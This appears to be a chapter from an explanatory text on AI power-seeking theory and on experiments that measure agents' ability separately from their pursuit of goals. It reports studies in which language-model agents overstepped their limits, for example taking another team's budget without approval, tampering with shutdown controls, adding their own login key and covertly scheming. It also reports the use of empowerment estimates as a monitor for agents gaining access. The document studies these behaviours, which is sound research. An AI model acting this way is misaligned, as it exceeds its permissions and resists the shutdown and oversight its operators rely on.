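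## Models that accept any goal: measuring ability and pursuit separately

When a system takes its goal as an input, as with robot controllers that accept a reward function and language models that accept a written request, researchers can give the same system different goals and compare what it does. They can't do this with a trained game player that always goes for the same sword. Changing the goal lets them test how well a system does on many goals separately from how hard it pursues any one of them.

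### A humanoid controller that accepts a reward function

In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, a controller trains before anyone specifies a reward function and can act on one supplied later without further training. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta Motivo, a controller of this kind trained to move a simulated human body.

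The method separates where an action leads from how good it is to be there. In the town with the one-way ferry, suppose γ is 0.9 and a driver is at home. Counting from the next hour, driving to the pool puts 1 unit of discounted time in the square and 9 at the pool. Taking the ferry puts 10 units on the island. So

value of the pool plan = R(square) + 9 × R(pool)

value of the ferry plan = 10 × R(island)

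A swimmer who values the pool at 1 and the island at 0.6 gets 9 from the pool plan and 6 from the ferry plan. A sunbather who values the island at 1 and everywhere else at 0 gets 0 from the pool plan and 10 from the ferry plan. A controller that has learned the numbers 1, 9 and 10 can immediately choose the better plan for either person.

A human body has far too many states for such a list, since 358 numbers describe a single moment. Tirinzoni and colleagues therefore train one network, B, to summarize each state as a short list of numbers, and another, F, to summarize where each action leads. To set a task, they take a sample of states, score them with the new reward function and compute

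z = average of r(s) × B(s) over the sampled states

where r(s) is the reward of state s. The list z represents the task. The estimated value of an action is F · z, which is high when the action leads to states that the reward function favours. If every reward is zero, z is a list of zeros and every action has an estimated value of zero. The body would still move, because the network always outputs something, but the reward function would have had no part in choosing the movement.

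Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the controller on 45 reward functions for behaviours ranging from slow poses to fast movements. For each one, they added up the reward over 300 steps, then averaged the results. The controller scored about 152. TD3, a standard algorithm that they retrained from scratch for every reward function, scored about 250. Task by task, the controller got 61% of the best score on average, and a much larger version got 72%. The smaller version took about 12 seconds to work out how to do a task and perform it.

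This average has nearly the same form as suboptimal POWER. The main difference is the distribution of goals, which here puts all its weight on 45 goals that people thought worth testing.

The training also favoured some goals. Practising on tasks spread over every possible z would be enough in theory, but Tirinzoni and colleagues mixed random tasks with poses to reach and recorded human movements, so that more of the network's capacity would be used for meaningful tasks. The controller's ability is broad but uneven, and it has trouble with movements on the ground, which are very different from anything in the recordings.

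Fifty people also compared clips of the controller and TD3. The two systems succeeded about equally often on the reward tasks, although TD3 collected much more reward. The raters found the controller more human-like in 83% of cases and TD3 in 4%. The reward functions left the style of movement open, and the controller had picked up its style from the recordings. Even a system that takes its goal as an input can have tendencies that the goal doesn't determine, and counting reward functions would not have predicted these tendencies.

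The study measures ability. To score high, the controller must respond to the reward functions it receives, but it doesn't have to pursue any goal between tasks.

### What a broadly able system must contain

A system that does well on enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a precise version of this claim.

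An agent here is a rule that takes the history and a goal, and returns an action. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals put these in sequence, such as "reach the bakery, then the pool, then home", or offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

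The theorem assumes an agent that can handle every goal up to some depth n with a failure rate of at most δ. This means that for each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any policy could have. Richens and colleagues then show how to recover, from the agent's choices alone, an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The estimate is wrong by at most

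√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

for any n greater than 1. In the town, the pool road is open nine days in ten, so P is 0.9 for reaching the pool. The bound then works out as follows:

| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 101 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| 101 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 1,001 | 0.9 | 0.04 |

An agent that usually fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it achieves very long goals a tenth as often as a perfect agent would.

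The proof asks the agent to choose between incompatible alternatives. For example, we could ask the driver to attempt the pool road ten times and get through either at least k times or fewer than k times. The driver's first turn shows which alternative it has picked. The probability of getting through at least nine times is about 0.74, and the probability of getting through all ten times is about 0.35. A perfect driver would therefore pick "at least k" for every k up to 9 and switch to "fewer than k" at 10. We can use the switching point to estimate roughly how often the road is open.

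Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Agents that plan only one step ahead are an exception. They can be optimal for every goal about the next state even though their choices give no information about the transition probabilities.

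The theorem is about ability. It takes the agent's goals as given and recovers the model, so it can't be used to infer which goals the agent has. Richens and colleagues say it proves that a world model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses the model in any particular way, such as for planning. A good route planner fits this description, since we could reconstruct the whole road map from its answers to enough questions.

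The result does support part of the argument about power. A van has a reason to drive off the ferry only if it can represent where the ferry goes, and a broadly able system is likely to contain that information. But the theorem doesn't cover the ferry itself, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. That assumption fails if the island has no return ferry or if shutdown is permanent. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to remove this limit.

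### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

If someone asks a language model how to free up disk space, it replies with text, and the disk doesn't change. A developer can turn the model into an agent by running it in a loop. A program gives the model an objective and a list of tools, runs each command the model returns, and sends back the result with a request for the next command. The loop ends when the model outputs that the task is finished or reaches the turn limit.

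Adding the loop doesn't change the network. The loop adds an objective that persists from step to step and a way to act on it, much like connecting the route planner to the van's steering. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), the loop also lets the model set its own next task, so the goal becomes one of the system's outputs.

It doesn't follow that a model in a loop pursues its objective with everything it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a goal that someone gives it. They measure it with the ratio

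goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

Suppose a model must build the tallest tower it can from two of five blocks. Choosing at random gives 15 cm on average, the model could reach 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. It gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A clumsier model that could reach only 16 cm, and does, has a goal-directedness of 1 because it makes full use of its ability, even though its tower is shorter.

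To estimate what a model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of a task separately. In the tower task, the blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error of about 10%. They measured how accurately the model estimated one block's height when that was its only job, then simulated how well it would build towers with estimates of that quality. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two equal towers and building the towers despite random slips and irrelevant text.

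They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to making full use of their abilities.

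The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across tasks, which suggests that it is a fairly stable property of a model. This order differed from the ranking by ability. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter worsened its results in the tower task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them, but they were still well below what it could have achieved.

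This measures pursuit, corrected for ability. It assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model was careless when it measured a single block, the estimate of its ability would be too low and its goal-directedness would look too high. The study also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing something else, such as finishing quickly, which it learned to do in training.

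The theorems about optimal behaviour in effect assume an agent with perfect ability and a goal-directedness of 1. Everitt and colleagues show that a model can have the ability to reach a goal without fully using it, even in a task with five blocks. The models they tested are well over a year old, so their scores may be a poor guide to current models.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent handled the sub-goals its task required well, but was sensitive to goal-like cues that had nothing to do with the task. So if an agent picks up something useful, we can't assume it did so because the thing was useful, since it may have been drawn to something that merely looked like a goal.

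### Measuring control without looking at the goal

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, tried to measure general ability without using the goals that people write for benchmarks. They estimated *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between an agent's action and the states that follow, given the agent's current state. Effective empowerment measures the control that a particular agent exercises as it actually behaves, whereas ordinary empowerment measures the most control that any agent could have from that state.

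In the town example, the self-driving van always takes the pool road from the square, so its action there carries no information and its effective empowerment is 0 bits. If travellers instead follow the route planner's directions to the home, the bakery and the pool equally often, their choice at the square determines which of the three places comes next, so it carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A system has high effective empowerment if it does different things on different occasions and each has a predictable result. Responding to many different goals is one good way to do this.

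Song and colleagues collected runs in which language models pursued a variety of assigned goals. They estimated effective empowerment using only the agent's observations and actions. The estimates were close to directly calculated values in two text-based puzzles where they could make the comparison. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, and performance also fell.

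Song and colleagues then compared four models on realistic websites. Estimated empowerment tracked average reward closely on three of the four kinds of site, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94, though four models is a small sample. The two were unrelated on the shopping site. They suggest that the agents could already navigate that site well and were held back by difficulty reasoning about prices.

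An agent can have high empowerment because its actions affect what it sees next, even if they don't help with its task. On a copy of Reddit, for example, the model Qwen2.5-32B had high empowerment but did badly at its tasks, because in 40% of its runs it went to real websites outside the test. In a customer-service test where every model failed almost every task, the smallest model had the highest empowerment. It invented a variety of invalid commands and got a variety of error messages back.

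The estimates also rose at moments when an agent gained access to more of its environment. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o find a username and password on a hidden page and log in to a shop's administration panel, which it managed in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative. The minus sign comes from the approximation.)

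The study proposes using the measure to watch for agents that gain more access than intended, which seems sensible for finding moments worth checking. But the task required GPT-4o to log in, so the jump shows that the position beyond the password offers more control, not that GPT-4o wanted control. On the whole, the study is evidence about ability rather than pursuit, because the estimator would give the same score whatever goal the agent's actions served.

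### When agents take forbidden shortcuts

To learn whether models seek resources or resist shutdown, researchers have to give them the chance and count how often they take it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven office tasks for agents working at a command line, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one, a cloud service is about to run out of budget, and the agent can ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent must finish its analyses before its own machine is decommissioned, and it can tamper with the shutdown controls.

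Ten models did each task in eight versions, three times per version, for 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The versions differ in one respect at a time, which makes it possible to see what drives the behaviour:

| Change to the task | Compared with | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
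|---|---|---|
| Official route blocked | Baseline | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | Baseline | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | Baseline | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | Baseline | 0.0 |
| Existential stakes added | Success described as critical | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | Permitted, useful shortcut | −7.6 |

In the baseline, where the official route was open and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official route was blocked, they took it in 37. Models hardly ever used a permitted shortcut that didn't help, which is good evidence that they usually took shortcuts for the sake of the task. Making the goal sound more important had no effect.

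Traces of individual runs fit this explanation. In 74 of the 83 cases where the trace clearly showed a shortcut aimed at the task, the agent had tried the official route first. When the budget was 500 credits short and the official route failed, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

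The study records ability and pursuit separately. When the official route was open, models completed 98.9% of the tasks, yet the rate of shortcuts ranged from zero to 17.3%, depending on the model. Because completion was so high, differences in ability at these tasks can't explain much of that range. The headline rate needs some care, because the published differences imply that 18 of the 86 cases came from versions in which the shortcut was allowed.

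Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, used a stricter definition. They made seven models act as administrators of a Linux computer and counted actions that gained resources, escaped oversight or resisted termination beyond what the task needed. For example, a model asked to secure remote logins might also add its own key so that it can always get back in. Some versions of the experiment warned the model that it would be terminated if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

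Azarm and colleagues estimate that the models sought power in 0 to about 5% of cases across 2,800 tasks, depending on the model. Other language models judged the cases and tended to flag too many, so the estimates include a correction based on human judgements. When the prompt explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time. They are therefore unlikely to overlook obvious cases, though they might still miss subtle ones.

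This study is relevant to pursuit, but its definition excludes most of what the theorems describe. For example, keeping a computer running because the task requires it would count as keeping options open in a theorem, but as ordinary work in *SysAdmin*.

### Taking the goal away

The agent has a task in all of these experiments. Testing whether the loop alone is enough to produce power-seeking would require comparing these results with runs of the same agent, with the same tools but no goal.

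*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) partly separates ability from pursuit by comparing agents that have a long-term goal and a short task with agents that have only the short task. Covert misbehaviour was much more common with the long-term goal. However, the assigned goals were themselves of kinds such as self-preservation, and the researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had already misbehaved.

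*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) studied agents that ran continuously, with a memory and feedback from their own earlier output but no external objective. Over 18 runs, each model showed its own characteristic pattern rather than acting at random. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that the models were trained on text people wrote. This is evidence about how models behave when nobody gives them a goal, and the behavior resembles the humanoid's human-like gait more than a search for options. But the agents could only observe and communicate. They had no resources to acquire and no off switch to disable, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done either.

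It is also hard to withhold a goal without hinting at one. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language models move around a grid where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. The instructions include no survival objective, but they describe the environment and the available actions, and the human writing used to train the models includes many games with similar rules. A model that gathers energy may value staying alive, or it may be playing the game in the usual way.

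### From a test result to a claim about most goals

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues write that their results don't by themselves confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. One reason is that the same action can have several causes. In earlier experiments they cite, language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and a follow-up analysis traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions. Their own comparison between useful and useless shortcuts partly addresses this problem, but it shows only that a shortcut was useful for the task.

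*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that "tends to" in the power-seeking theorems refers to orbits of objectives, not to any fixed agent. To match the theorems, an experiment would have to vary the goal as the proofs do.

Someone could run this experiment on a controller that accepts any reward function by putting it in the eight-state environment and giving it each of the 1,680 rearrangements from the Pac-Man section in turn. An optimal controller that maximized average reward, and avoided shutdown whenever that tied for best, would shut down in only 321 of them. If a real controller shut down in 800, that would show it was neither optimal nor retargetable enough for the 3-to-1 guarantee to apply. The theorems would still hold, because Turner and his co-authors have proved them. If the controller avoided shutdown in 1,260 or more, at least three times as often as it shut down, its behaviour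 would match the guarantee in that environment, but we still wouldn't know which reward function its owners were going to use.

For language models, it isn't clear what the rearrangements would be. Swapping the value of "the service keeps running" with the value of "another team loses its credits" gives a goal that hardly any user would type. The seven office tasks are also far from a random sample of goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed them so that the shortcut would usually help, and so fixed in advance the proportion of goals it would serve, which is the quantity the theorems are about.
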